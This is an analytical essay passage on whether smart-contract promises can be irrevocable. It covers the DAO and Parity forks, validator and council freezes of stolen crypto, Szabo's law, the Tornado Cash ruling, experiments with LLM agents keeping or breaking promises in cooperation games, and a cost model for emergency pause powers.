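The DAO was an investment fund that ran on smart contracts. In June 2016 an attacker found that the withdrawal function could be called again before the contract had updated its records, and used this to withdraw far more than its share. The fund's rules kept the stolen ether in a separate contract for several weeks before the attacker could spend it. During the debate that followed, some people argued that the code had run as written and that investors had accepted this. In an online vote weighted by ether, about 87% supported a fork, though only around 5% of all ether took part. On 20 July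 most of the network switched to software that moved the fund's ether to a new contract, from which investors could withdraw it. The new software did this by changing the balances, without editing the DAO's code.

Parity, an Ethereum software company, offered a multisig wallet that took most of its code from a single shared contract. The company had left that contract without an owner. In November 2017 a user claimed ownership of it and then triggered its self-destruct function, apparently by accident. This erased the shared code and left 587 wallets unable to send the roughly 514,000 ether they held, worth around $150 million at the time. The wallets' own code was intact but had no way to use a replacement contract, so their owners could only ask for a change to Ethereum's rules. In April 2018 a Parity developer proposed restoring the shared code. In an online vote weighted by ether, about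 55% opposed the idea. Parity said it did not want to split the chain, and the ether stayed locked.

Several differences could explain why the requests turned out differently. The DAO had attracted roughly 14% of all ether, so many of the people deciding had money in it, while the Parity wallets held about 0.5%. The DAO's users also had to stop a thief before a deadline, whereas nobody was about to take the Parity ether, so delay hurt only its owners. And by 2018 people had seen the DAO fork split the chain. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences was decisive.

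Two smaller cases suggest that the size of a loss does not determine whether a fork reverses it. Arruñada and Garicano (2018), in *Blockchain*, report that in 2014 a thief took about $2 million in VeriCoin, and its developers recovered the money with a hard fork. Nxt lost $1.75 million to a theft the same year. Its developers also proposed a hard fork, but it was rejected, and most of the money was returned only after negotiations and a ransom. The supplier of a 60-unit dataset can still ignore the possibility of a fork, but someone with $100 million in a contract cannot be sure whether one would happen.

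### Freezes that need no fork

A hard fork is slow because many people must install new software. Some chains offer a quicker way to intervene. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 had active functions for freezing funds and another 19 could add them with fairly small changes, together about 21% of the chains scanned. Some chains write a list of blocked addresses into their software, as BNB Chain did after its 2022 bridge theft. Others let each validator load the list from a settings file.

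The count depends on what qualifies as a freezing function, as VeChain's dispute with Bybit shows. It also doesn't measure how much money is on each chain, and it leaves out what people can do without a freezing function. Ethereum had none in 2016, but its users still took the attacker's ether. The scan is more useful for estimating how much preparation a freeze would need than for judging whether one could happen.

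In May 2025, after an attacker took more than $200 million from the exchange Cetus, Sui's validators used a settings file to block all transactions from the attacker's addresses, which trapped about $162 million. The block worked because a transaction on Sui needs the approval of validators with more than two thirds of the stake, so a little over a third can stop it by refusing. A later vote, with 90.9% of the stake in favor of recovering the money, allowed an upgrade that moved it without the attacker's signature. Later counterparties on Sui have therefore learned that validators can stop an account within hours without a vote, and that an account's private key no longer guarantees control of its money if nearly everyone else agrees to override it.

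Arbitrum One is a separate chain that relies on contracts on Ethereum for its security. Ether on Arbitrum is in effect a claim on ether in one of those contracts. A Security Council of twelve people can upgrade the contracts immediately if nine of them sign. In April 2026 the council intervened after somebody stole $292 million from Kelp DAO, an Ethereum application. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send transactions in another account's name. It used this version to move 30,766 ether out of the thief's account and then restored the original contract, all in a single step. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued the ether at about $71.1 million. Releasing it requires a further decision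 by Arbitrum's governance.

This case affects the fourth premise more than the other cases do. Choosing ether protects a contract from a freeze on Ethereum itself, but on Arbitrum nine people could take the ether. Their power lay in the right to upgrade, so a counterparty who compared the message contract's code from the day before the freeze with the code from the day after would have found no change and missed that power. Several people who replied to the notice approved of the rescue but asked when the council may act this way, and one complained that it had published no criteria. Until the council publishes criteria, counterparties can only guess from past cases when it may act.

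The largest freezes so far followed the theft from Binance, a crypto exchange, on 29 October 2026. The attacker moved about $6.3 billion out of Binance's wallets, mostly within 20 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* (Tomlin, 2026) explains that the attacker could sign with the key to one of Binance's main wallets. The blockchain therefore processed the transfers as valid instructions from the owner.

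Whether anyone could freeze the stolen money depended mainly on which asset it was in. The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026) reports that Tether says it froze more than $1.5 billion of its stablecoin within 30 minutes. Circle froze more than $800 million. IBTimes UK cites the analysis firm TRM Labs, which put the total frozen at about $2.7 billion and estimated that the attacker still had more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion. No issuer could freeze those assets, but Arbitrum's council froze another 8,426 ether because it was on Arbitrum.

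This means an issuer can freeze a dataset supplier's stablecoins even after the contract has paid, for example if the buyer turns out to have paid with stolen money. Tether also follows the US government's sanctions list, and The Paypers reports that it froze nearly $550 million in 2026 over links to Iran. Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion of its tokens in total, and has returned about 1.2 billion obtained through fraud and theft to their owners or to the authorities. A supplier who accepts stablecoins must therefore care where the buyer's money came from, although the contract was supposed to let strangers deal without knowing each other.

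### Should there be exceptions at all?

One answer is a rule that nobody may change a blockchain except for technical maintenance. Vlad Zamfir, an Ethereum researcher, called this rule "Szabo's law" after Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who introduced the term "smart contract." The rule would allow people to repair a fault that threatened the network, but not to move somebody's money because they thought it fair. The DAO fork and the Parity rescue would both have broken it. If people followed the rule, counterparties would not have to guess which victims the community would sympathise with.

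Zamfir rejected the rule in a 2019 essay, *Against Szabo's Law, For a New Crypto Legal System*. He argued that refusing to intervene is also a way of governing, since people have to adopt the rule and enforce it against those who want changes. In his view, blockchain communities already have something like a legal system, and should develop ways to handle disputes instead of ruling them out. The Parity vote supports at least the first part of his argument, because people could have released the locked ether and decided not to.

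It is not always clear whether a change to a blockchain is maintenance or interference. Arruñada and Garicano mention that Bitcoin forked in 2010 after someone created billions of bitcoins. The fork was surely a repair, but it also took the new coins away from whoever had created them. In 2024, an Ethereum upgrade meant to simplify the network's design largely stopped the self-destruct function from deleting a contract's code. The Parity accident could not happen in the same way now, but the upgrade also changed the behaviour of contracts whose developers had relied on self-destruction, even though nobody had touched their code.

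Arbitrum's Security Council has used the same emergency upgrade power for two repairs and for the Kelp freeze. In October 2025, it fixed a fault in the chain's software about two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation asked it to, according to the foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). In May 2026, a month after the freeze, it repaired a governance contract in which a vulnerability could have removed the right to submit proposals, according to the foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* of 24 May 2026. Szabo's rule would allow both repairs but not the freeze. Because the rule concerns the purpose of a change, which code cannot check, a counterparty who relies on it is relying on the restraint of whoever has the power to make repairs.

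The alternative is to give nobody that power. Arruñada and Garicano explain the drawbacks by comparing a platform with a central owner, such as Apple's app store, with a decentralised blockchain. Apple can change its rules in ways that make developers' earlier work worthless, which is the danger that the proposal in the a16z essay was meant to remove. On a decentralised blockchain, everyone can refuse to install a change, so nobody can impose a loss on anyone else. But this freedom also makes it hard to make changes that would benefit the network as a whole while harming some of its members. Arruñada and Garicano expect a central owner to make too many changes, because it ignores much of the harm to developers, and a decentralised network to make too few, or to split when only some people accept a change.

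When a blockchain splits, both chains keep a copy of each smart contract, so an escrow that holds ether could pay the seller in two different currencies. But the issuer of a dollar stablecoin has only one set of dollars, so it will honour the tokens on only one of the chains. When Ethereum changed the way it chooses validators in 2022, the issuers Circle and Tether announced in advance which version they would support. For anyone who relies on stablecoins, the issuer's choice will probably decide which chain matters, whatever the validators prefer.

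Despite these problems, Arruñada and Garicano see some value in forks that reverse transactions. Economists call breaking a contract "efficient breach" when it does more good than keeping it. Nobody can write a smart contract that covers every event, so a fork can offer a way out in extreme cases. This seems a fair description of the DAO fork, provided that people can recognise an extreme case and agree on it in time, though the Parity owners would no doubt say that theirs was extreme too.

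Elem and Talmon note that users often demand intervention during a crisis but at other times regard the power to intervene as a dangerous back door. Both attitudes make sense for people who do not know which side of the next dispute they will be on.

### Code that nobody can own

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), an American appeals court had to decide whether a contract that nobody can control belongs to anyone. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a group of Ethereum contracts that pool many users' deposits so that outsiders cannot easily tell whose money comes out. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to change the main contracts. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the contracts because North Korean hackers had used them to launder stolen money, and six users sued.

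The law allows the Treasury to block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The court ruled that Tornado Cash's immutable contracts were not property, because nobody could own or control them or prevent others from using them. It pointed out that the contracts kept working for everyone, including the North Koreans, despite the sanctions. It did not extend this reasoning to contracts that somebody can still change. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

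The ruling is good evidence that developers can give up control, since the government had every reason to show that somebody still had it. It also gives developers a legal reason to do so, because the government may be able to treat a contract as property if its developer keeps an emergency key. However, the court was interpreting a single sanctions law, and the authorities had other ways to act that didn't require control of the contracts. Elem and Talmon record that Circle blocked about $75,000 of its stablecoin at Tornado Cash addresses. Prosecutors also charged the people behind the project, and in August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

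### Who can bring about an intervention

Irrevocability is a matter of degree even when a contract has no keys. It depends on how many people would have to agree to stop the contract, how quickly they could act, and what would persuade them. Nine signatures were enough on Arbitrum, whereas the DAO fork took weeks of argument and needed most of Ethereum to accept it.

For a promise, though, the supplier mainly needs to know whether the buyer can bring about an intervention. If strangers hold the power to intervene, the buyer has no added temptation to break the promise unless it can get them to use that power. The strangers' power does add a risk of accidents. If there is a 5% chance that an outsider blocks the payment completely and the supplier loses the 40 it spent on the dataset, the supplier's average gain at a price of 60 falls from 20 to 17, which it can easily accept. The Sui, Arbitrum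 and Binance freezes all targeted suspected thieves, and none let a buyer avoid paying for something.

When the promisor is also the issuer, however, it may be able to freeze its counterparty's tokens. Elem and Talmon list a freeze by World Liberty Financial, a crypto company associated with the Trump family, of about $107 million of its own tokens that belonged to Justin Sun, one of its investors. The company said it was protecting users, while Sun said he had done nothing wrong and asked it to unlock his tokens. Whoever was right, the company could stop an investor from using tokens it had sold him. In October 2026 the same company helped freeze the money stolen from Binance. It can use the same power in its own disputes, including those with counterparties who welcomed that freeze.

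Small deals can also attract attention when many of them share a contract. If thousands of suppliers use one contract that holds $100 million, an intervention aimed at a thief could delay all their payments. A supplier who wanted to avoid this could ask for a separate copy of a well-tested contract, payment in ether on Ethereum itself, and an oracle that the buyer did not choose. That payment would be about as close to irrevocable as is possible at present. But the supplier would have to accept the risk that ether loses value before the dataset is finished, which stablecoins are designed to avoid.

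## Whether people and AI agents respond to binding code

The dataset buyer could offer a contract that pays on delivery but that an independent council can pause. The buyer cannot go back on the promise, so it is binding, but the contract is not unstoppable. If suppliers accept it as readily as a contract that nobody can pause, the case for irrevocable code is much weaker, because a developer could keep a power to intervene without losing any business. Evidence that counterparties deal more when a promise is binding therefore does not by itself show that they care whether anyone can override it.

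### What people do with their own money

Stablecoins are evidence that people do not care much whether code is binding. Tether and Circle can freeze their tokens, but people still use them on a large scale.

This shows only that these users value a steady dollar price more than protection from a freeze. Suppose a supplier expects 60 and thinks there is a 1% chance that the issuer will freeze the money for good, which is an average loss of 0.6. If the buyer pays in ether instead, a 10% fall in its price costs the supplier 6. A supplier who strongly dislikes freezes could still sensibly choose the stablecoin. Also, the issuer is usually not a party to the deal, and people might refuse a token that their own debtor could freeze.

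A better test would compare deposits in two applications that differ only in whether somebody can change them. Such pairs are hard to find because an application that nobody can upgrade is often also simpler or older, and people may trust it because it has survived. Pools on the exchange application Balancer come closer to this test. These pools are contracts that hold tokens for others to trade against, and Elem and Talmon describe how some of them could be paused only for a fixed period. The code stayed the same after that period ended, but nobody could pause it any more. If depositors value unstoppable code, deposits in these pools should have grown around the expiry date compared with similar pools that could still be paused. The comparison would miss depositors who moved early because they knew the date, and would show no effect if most depositors had never heard of the pause.

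Elem and Talmon assume that a power to intervene has a standing cost: it makes an application less valuable even if nobody ever uses it. To gauge this cost, they measure opinion rather than prices or deposits, on the theory that the cost is lower when the community approves of intervention. They collected 271 posts from forums and Twitter and scored them with VADER, a program that rates the emotional tone of a text from −1 to +1, mainly by looking up its words in a list. The average score was +0.028, close to neutral.

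That average gives ten groups of posts equal weight, although one group has 3 posts and another has 50. Weighting every post equally gives an average of about +0.007. Posts about StakeWise's recovery of stolen tokens averaged +0.210, while posts about an intervention at the lending service Aave averaged −0.201. Of the general Twitter discussions, the one about recovering money scored +0.236 and the one about emergency pauses scored −0.128. People may like getting money back more than they like the power that makes it possible. But a word list is a crude measure of this, because someone who praises a pause may also use words such as "attack" and "stolen."

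Elem and Talmon conclude that the scores validate their prediction that approval lowers the standing cost, but testing that prediction would require measuring the cost, which the scores don't do. The posts also come from discussions of particular rescues or of hacks in general, whereas a depositor choosing where to put money has to decide whether to accept a power that somebody may use later.

### Why AI agents may need binding promises more

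An AI agent that cheats may not have to keep the same name afterwards, as a human supplier usually does. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that people can start and end agents at will, so an agent may never build up the stable reputation that makes others trust its promises. Agents are also easy to copy, so an agent's hundred satisfied customers may all be copies of itself.

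Much research on cooperation between AI systems had assumed that an agent could prove which program it was running, or that a trusted mediator would vouch for it. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) objected that a mediator can take bribes or favour itself, and cited the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions. They also thought regulation was too slow for markets in which programs and people trade together. They made an early case for blockchains as a remedy. Several of them worked for the Ethereum Foundation, and others for a blockchain research company and an investor in digital assets, so they had an interest in that remedy.

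Sun and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the approach. Whoever assembles the next block can see other people's pending orders and insert their own before or after them. Proving mathematically that an AI model ran as promised made the model 10 to 20 times slower, even for one as small as GPT-2. Penalising cheats afterwards takes less computation, but it fails when the profit from cheating far exceeds the penalty, and they cite a case where this led to a $20 million loss. False information is also a danger, as it is for the escrow that relies on an oracle. The paper reports no experiments and ends by asking others to run some.

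AI agents may also have an advantage over people because they can read code. In the earlier example, a supplier who expected to gain 20 could not afford an audit that cost 30. If an agent can check the same contract for 1, strangers can rely on custom code even for small deals. An agent that misses some hidden pauses is still good enough if it finds them often enough to discourage buyers from keeping them.

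Agents need binding code most when their principal is anonymous or out of legal reach. An agent buying a dataset for a well-known company needs it less, because the supplier can sue the company, and the company's reputation is at stake however many copies of the agent it deletes.

### Contracts compared with reputation

Agents might not need binding contracts if someone kept a reliable record of their behaviour. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The models played four social dilemmas, games where each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate.

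In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to pay into a common pool. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers gain by undercutting each other. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times.

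Without any help, the newer models defected nearly every time. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that should, in theory, let selfish players cooperate:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember what happened.
- Under reputation, players change partners each round but see what the new partner did recently. A longer version of the record also covers the partner's earlier partners.
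- Under mediation, a player can hand its decision to a program whose plan everyone knows. The program might cooperate if all players use it and defect otherwise.
- Under a contract, players make payments to each other that depend on what they do.

For example, a contract in the prisoner's dilemma could require anyone who defects against a cooperator to give that player 2 points. A player then gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other player does. The models wrote the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves and voted on which proposal to use. They could still reject the winning contract or decline to use the mediator.

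In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | Payoff after better models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, shorter record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
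| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation worked surprisingly poorly. When the models could see a partner's record, they cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. An agent would have gained little from keeping its word. This is a different problem from the one Wyse and colleagues describe, and a permanent identity would not solve it.

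Repetition does much better, and it matches contracts once the weaker models become rare. This fits the earlier argument that people who expect to deal with each other again need a binding promise less. Contracts had their clearest advantage in the mixed population, where a model could meet a partner that played badly. A market full of strangers is probably more like this mixed population.

Contracts also moved points between the players. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it could have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. The models also had trouble writing some contracts. In the trust game, proposals from every model except Claude made cooperation a sensible choice for both players only 50% to 67% of the time.

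The experiment does not isolate the effect of binding, because it had no version in which players made the same agreement but could then ignore it. Tewolde and colleagues left out non-binding agreements because, in theory, a selfish player would defect anyway. Also, no player or outsider could cancel a contract after the players accepted it.

### Contracts compared with promises

Wyse and colleagues did include promises that players could break. In their game, CT-Bench, two copies of the same model try to cross a board of 16 squares. Stepping on a red square uses up a red chip and stepping on a blue one uses up a blue chip, but one player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. Each also has two green chips for the neutral corners. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

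The players can promise to help each other. One might agree to pay for the other's next step on a red square in return for a step on a blue one. But whoever receives help first can refuse to return it, just as the dataset buyer can refuse to pay after delivery.

In some versions of the game, the players could also negotiate a contract before the first move. One type of coded contract listed particular squares and who would supply the chips for them. The game then took the chips automatically, and a player who had run out of the necessary chips scored zero. Another type of coded contract shared the points for finishing. In a natural-language contract, the record of the negotiation served as the agreement, and another model judged before each move whether the agreement covered it.

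Six models, all released in 2025, played on 80 boards. Both players finished in 60% of games on average without a contract, and in 79% with a coded contract for squares.

| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Both finished without a contract | Both finished with a coded contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% |
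| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 44% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 26% | 68% |

The commitment argument predicts that models that break more promises will gain more from a contract. Qwen3-30B broke nearly all its promises and gained the most, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept nearly all of its promises and gained little. But Llama 4 Scout broke more than half of its promises and gained nothing, which doesn't fit the prediction. Most models played each board only once, so small differences are unreliable.

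A variation of the game better supports the argument. When players could swap chips on the spot instead of promising future help, both finished in 65% of games without a contract and 71% with a coded one. The contract added 6 percentage points, compared with 19 when players had to rely on promises. This fits the expectation that a binding contract should matter more when one side has to act first.

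However, making a contract binding was not enough by itself. Both players finished in only 57% of games with a natural-language contract, although the game enforced those contracts too. On the boards where each player needed the other's chips, the figure was 46%, compared with 61% without any contract. The judge's mistakes were too rare to explain this, with only 3 in the 1,155 moves it approved. The natural-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but usually not quite enough, so the players still had to make further deals during the game. With a natural-language contract they proposed about half as many, and often explained that the contract already covered what they needed. The coded contract may have helped partly because a short list makes it easy to see what is missing.

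The negotiations were the same for both kinds of contract, but only the coded kind improved the results. This makes it less likely that the coded contract helped only by giving the players a chance to talk. A cleaner test would give players the same list of squares without enforcing it.

The benefits were also uneven. On 40 of the boards, one player could finish alone and the other needed help. A coded contract for squares raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's score, so the stronger player had little reason to sign. When the players negotiated over points instead, the contracts were often one-sided, and in 39% of those negotiations only one player would receive any points from the other. GPT-4.1 also negotiated better terms from the stronger position when it could see the other player's situation, securing a net 12.9 points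 instead of 5.1. Letting agents inspect each other may therefore make a deal easier to trust, but it can also reveal which agent needs the deal more.

Neither player could cancel a contract. The judge had some discretion, but only over what the players had agreed, so it could not suspend an agreement for producing a result that seemed wrong. Wyse and colleagues leave renegotiation and other kinds of enforcement for future work.

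### Commitments with and without a way out

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, varied how firmly an agent was bound. They used seven models available in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In each simulation, copies of one model played all the roles.

In the bank-run setting, 15 depositors have 15 units in a bank between them. A depositor gets 1 per unit by withdrawing early, or 1.114 by staying to the end if the bank survives. The bank has little cash, so to pay for early withdrawals it must sell assets for 0.85 that would later be worth 1.131. It fails if withdrawals exceed about 8.5 units, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. In the debt setting, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. In the crowdfunding setting,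 a project needs pledges from 14 of 15 backers.

Fu and colleagues compared three commitment arrangements with a version without commitments. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder could offer agents a bonus for committing, and an agent who accepted could not leave before the agreed time. In the second, the same party could ask agents to commit without a bonus, and an agent could end the commitment with one round's notice. In the third, the depositors, lenders or backers formed their own coalition, which members could leave only after a notice period and could not rejoin. The simulation enforced every commitment while it lasted. The table gives the share of 35 simulations that succeeded, meaning the bank survived, the borrower paid every lender or the project went ahead.

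| Setting | No commitments | Paid, no early exit | Unpaid, exit with notice | Coalition, exit with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Debt | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Crowdfunding | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

Enforced commitments clearly helped, but in the bank and debt settings, agents did better with commitments they could leave than with those they could not. This result is not good evidence against irrevocable promises, because the arrangements differ in too many other ways. The bonuses added to the bank's debts and brought it closer to failure, so it offered them sparingly. On average, agents committed 8.9 units of deposits when the bank paid for commitments and 11.9 when they formed a coalition. The arrangements also differed in what information agents had and who moved first. In crowdfunding, the paid commitments did better because of a single model,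 Claude Sonnet 5, whose projects went ahead in all five simulations with bonuses and in none of the others.

Fu and colleagues think early commitments gave the remaining agents confidence. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of the simulations succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. In the bank run, uncommitted depositors estimated their chance of withdrawing at near 20% if there was a coalition and near 53% if there wasn't. One Claude depositor under the unpaid agreement cited the amount others had committed as a reason to stay.

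There is a simpler explanation for part of this. If depositors lock up about 6.5 of the 15 units, the others can withdraw at most 8.5, and the bank survives even if all of them panic. Coalition members locked up an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone. Outsiders knew about the coalition only if its members voted to tell them, but they could see that few people were withdrawing. They may have been responding to that rather than to the commitments. The commitments would then have worked by keeping money in the bank, whether or not anyone found them believable.

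Fu and colleagues nearly had a way to separate these explanations. In the version without commitments, the instructions for depositors describe a non-binding promise. Depositors can break it and withdraw, but others will hear about it. This rule had no effect because there was nothing to promise. Testing a coalition that used it would show how much of the benefit comes from enforcement.

The agents in this experiment could sometimes release themselves, but nobody else could release them. All three experiments have therefore tested binding, at least roughly, but none has tested unstoppability. The researchers also told the agents the rules, so no agent had to read a commitment's code to find out whether it was real.

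### An experiment that would test unstoppability

The dataset deal would make a suitable test. An agent playing the supplier can make a dataset for 40, and states the lowest price at which it would do the work. The experimenter varies how the buyer promises to pay:

| Promise | Who can stop the payment | Chance that an honest buyer's payment fails |
|---|---|---|
| A plain promise | The buyer | 5% |
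| A contract with the buyer's pause | The buyer | 5% |
| A contract with a council's pause | An independent council | 5%, because the council makes mistakes |
| A contract with no pause | Nobody | 5%, because of technical faults |

If suppliers ask for less when the buyer cannot pause the contract, they value a promise that binds. Comparing the last two contracts tests whether they also value one that nobody can override. The supplier loses its 40 equally often under both, so a supplier who cares only about the average result should ask for 40 ÷ 0.95, or about 42, under either. If suppliers ask for 42 when nobody can pause the contract and 50 when a council can, they are charging 8 for the council's power beyond the risk it creates. That 8 would be an estimate of the standing cost that Elem and Talmon assume. If suppliers ask for 42 under both, they care about how often they get paid, but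 not about whether anyone has the power to stop the payment.

The experiment would need many more trials than the five simulations Fu and colleagues ran for each combination of model, setting and arrangement. Even if all five fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 43%. To tell whether suppliers accept a fixed price 90% of the time or only 80%, an experimenter would need about 200 independent deals for each kind of promise.

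In half of the deals, the agents should receive the contract's code instead of a description, and some of the contracts should contain a hidden upgrade key. This would show whether agents can recognise irrevocable code, which they must do before they can prefer it. People should play the same game for real money, since they and AI agents may differ in whether they dislike a council's power.

Some of the deliveries should also be fake. Buyers may offer more when the council has a pause that can stop payment for a worthless dataset, and this increase could outweigh any extra amount that suppliers demand.

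## What the power to stop is worth when code goes wrong

The fifth premise is that the parties gain more from the commitment than they lose when the code is wrong. In the dataset example, a believable promise rescues a deal worth 60. The loss is harder to estimate because it depends on how often contracts fail, how much money they hold at the time, and how much of that money someone with the power to intervene would have saved.

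Elem and Talmon put these amounts into one formula. For an arrangement m, such as a pause controlled by a council, the expected cost is

ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σ Pr[h] × (Time(m) × DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m))

CentralizationCost is the standing cost of having the power. The rest is the average cost of incidents. Each kind of incident, h, has a probability Pr[h] and costs money at a steady rate, DamageRate(h), until somebody stops it. Time(m) is how long stopping it takes. BlastRate(m) is the harm the intervention does to everyone else, a single amount that doesn't grow with time, despite the name.

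An incident on 18 April 2026 shows who "everyone else" might be. KPK manages money for the organisation behind Balancer, an exchange application. According to KPK's *rsETH Exploit*, it received an alert at 18:54 about suspicious transfers of a token called rsETH, and by 19:07 the lending service Compound had paused three of its markets. Balancer's treasury, which had nothing to do with the theft, could not withdraw the money it had in Compound. It lost nothing, but might have if it had needed the money urgently.

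Elem and Talmon count this harm only once because they think a three-hour pause is not three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. That may be true of an application's reputation, but it is less convincing for a seller who has to report a delivery by a deadline, or a borrower who has to add collateral before a lender sells what is already posted.

### A worked example

Suppose many buyers and suppliers use one escrow contract that holds $100 million. Each year there is a 2% chance of an attack that drains $500,000 a minute, and a pause costs other users $1 million. These figures are invented, but the response times are close to those Elem and Talmon found.

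| Who can pause the contract | Time to stop the attack | Loss in an attack | Average yearly cost, before any standing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 30 minutes | $15 million | $320,000 |
| A council | 75 minutes | $37.5 million | $770,000 |
| A vote | 3 days | $100 million | $2.02 million |
| Nobody | Never | $100 million | $2 million |

The vote does slightly worse than having no pause, because it arrives after the money has gone and still disrupts everyone. (Taken literally, the formula would charge the vote $2.16 billion for three days of losses, so it needs a cap at the amount in the contract.)

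The council's pause saves $1.23 million a year, or 1.23% of the deposits, compared with irrevocable code. It is worth having only if its standing cost is lower than that. For a payment of 60 held in escrow for a month, the saving is about 0.06. If suppliers asked for even 0.1 more because they disliked the council's power, the parties would do better without the pause. A pause is worth much more to a lending service that holds deposits for years than to an escrow for short deals.

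The result therefore depends on the standing cost, the least certain part of the formula. Elem and Talmon calculate it as the application's market value, times a discount rate, times (1 − s), where s is the average sentiment score from their survey of posts. Their overall score of +0.028 lowers the cost by only 2.8%, so the discount rate, which they don't measure, determines nearly all of it. They acknowledge that the standing cost and the disruption are best treated as "structured thinking tools," which seems right.

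### What happened in 705 incidents

The benefits are easier to measure. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and excluded those that no emergency power could have helped with. Ten of these were collapses of whole businesses or currencies, such as FTX and Terra, with combined losses of $61.8 billion. Another 94, with losses of $7.4 billion, included phishing and thefts by developers. The remaining 601 were technical failures, with losses of $9.6 billion, in which somebody could in theory have intervened. Somebody did intervene in 130 of them, and Elem and Talmon examined 52 of those closely.

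| Who intervened | Cases | Typical time to contain the incident | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Councils | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Votes | 5 | Days or weeks | 87.8% |

The 38.0% success figure appears to be the share of the money saved in each case, averaged over the cases, rather than the share of attempts in which key holders succeeded. On Sui, for instance, validators froze about $162 million of $220 million, and the case was scored as 73%.

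Votes seem to be good at deciding what to do with money that can no longer move, as Elem and Talmon also point out, but the last row doesn't show that votes work best. Its five cases are the DAO fork, the recovery on Sui, VeChain's blocklist, a hard fork on Gnosis Chain and a change to Maker's rules when the stablecoin USDC lost its peg in 2023. On Sui and Gnosis Chain, validators had frozen the money before the vote. In the DAO case, the fund's own rules kept the ether from moving for several weeks. The Maker vote dealt with a price shock rather than a theft.

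The difference between key holders and councils is not very reliable either. If two of the nine councils had failed completely instead of succeeding completely, their average would have fallen from 54.4% to about 32%. Councils may also have had easier cases.

Most interventions saved little. Elem and Talmon compared narrow interventions, which affect one function or a few accounts, with broad ones, which stop a whole application or chain. On average, narrow interventions saved 43.5% of the money at stake and broad ones saved 40.4%. The medians were much lower, at 25.8% for narrow interventions and 10.0% for broad ones, because a few very successful cases raise the averages.

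This is partly because a theft can be over within a single transaction, too fast for even a key holder who responds in five minutes to save that contract. When an attacker hit an application called Cork Protocol in May 2025, the team paused its remaining markets within about an hour, but the targeted market had already lost its money. In such cases a pause protects only what the attacker has not yet reached, and the formula is misleading because it uses a steady rate of damage.

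The response times are also measured from the first credible alert, which may come long after the theft. Nobody noticed the $625 million theft from the Ronin bridge in 2022 for six days, so a key holder who responded half an hour after the first alert would still have acted six days too late.

### What would have happened anyway

The 130 cases with an intervention account for $7.51 billion of the $9.6 billion lost, an average of about $58 million each. The other 471 cases lost an average of about $4.4 million each. The average loss is 13 times larger in cases with an intervention probably because people intervene when a lot of money is at stake and because large applications are more likely to have somebody on duty, rather than because interventions make losses larger.

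The 52 closely checked cases could make interventions look more successful than they usually are. Elem and Talmon chose them because the timing and outcome were well documented, and a team that rescued its users' money has more reason to publish a detailed account than a team that intervened too late.

To know what an intervention saved, we would need to know what would have happened without it. Some attackers stop by themselves, run out of things to steal, or give the money back. When the lending application Euler lost $197 million in March 2023, it had no administrator who could step in quickly, and it recovered funds by negotiating with the attacker. If a council had paused Euler after the theft, the council's supporters might have credited the pause with the recovery.

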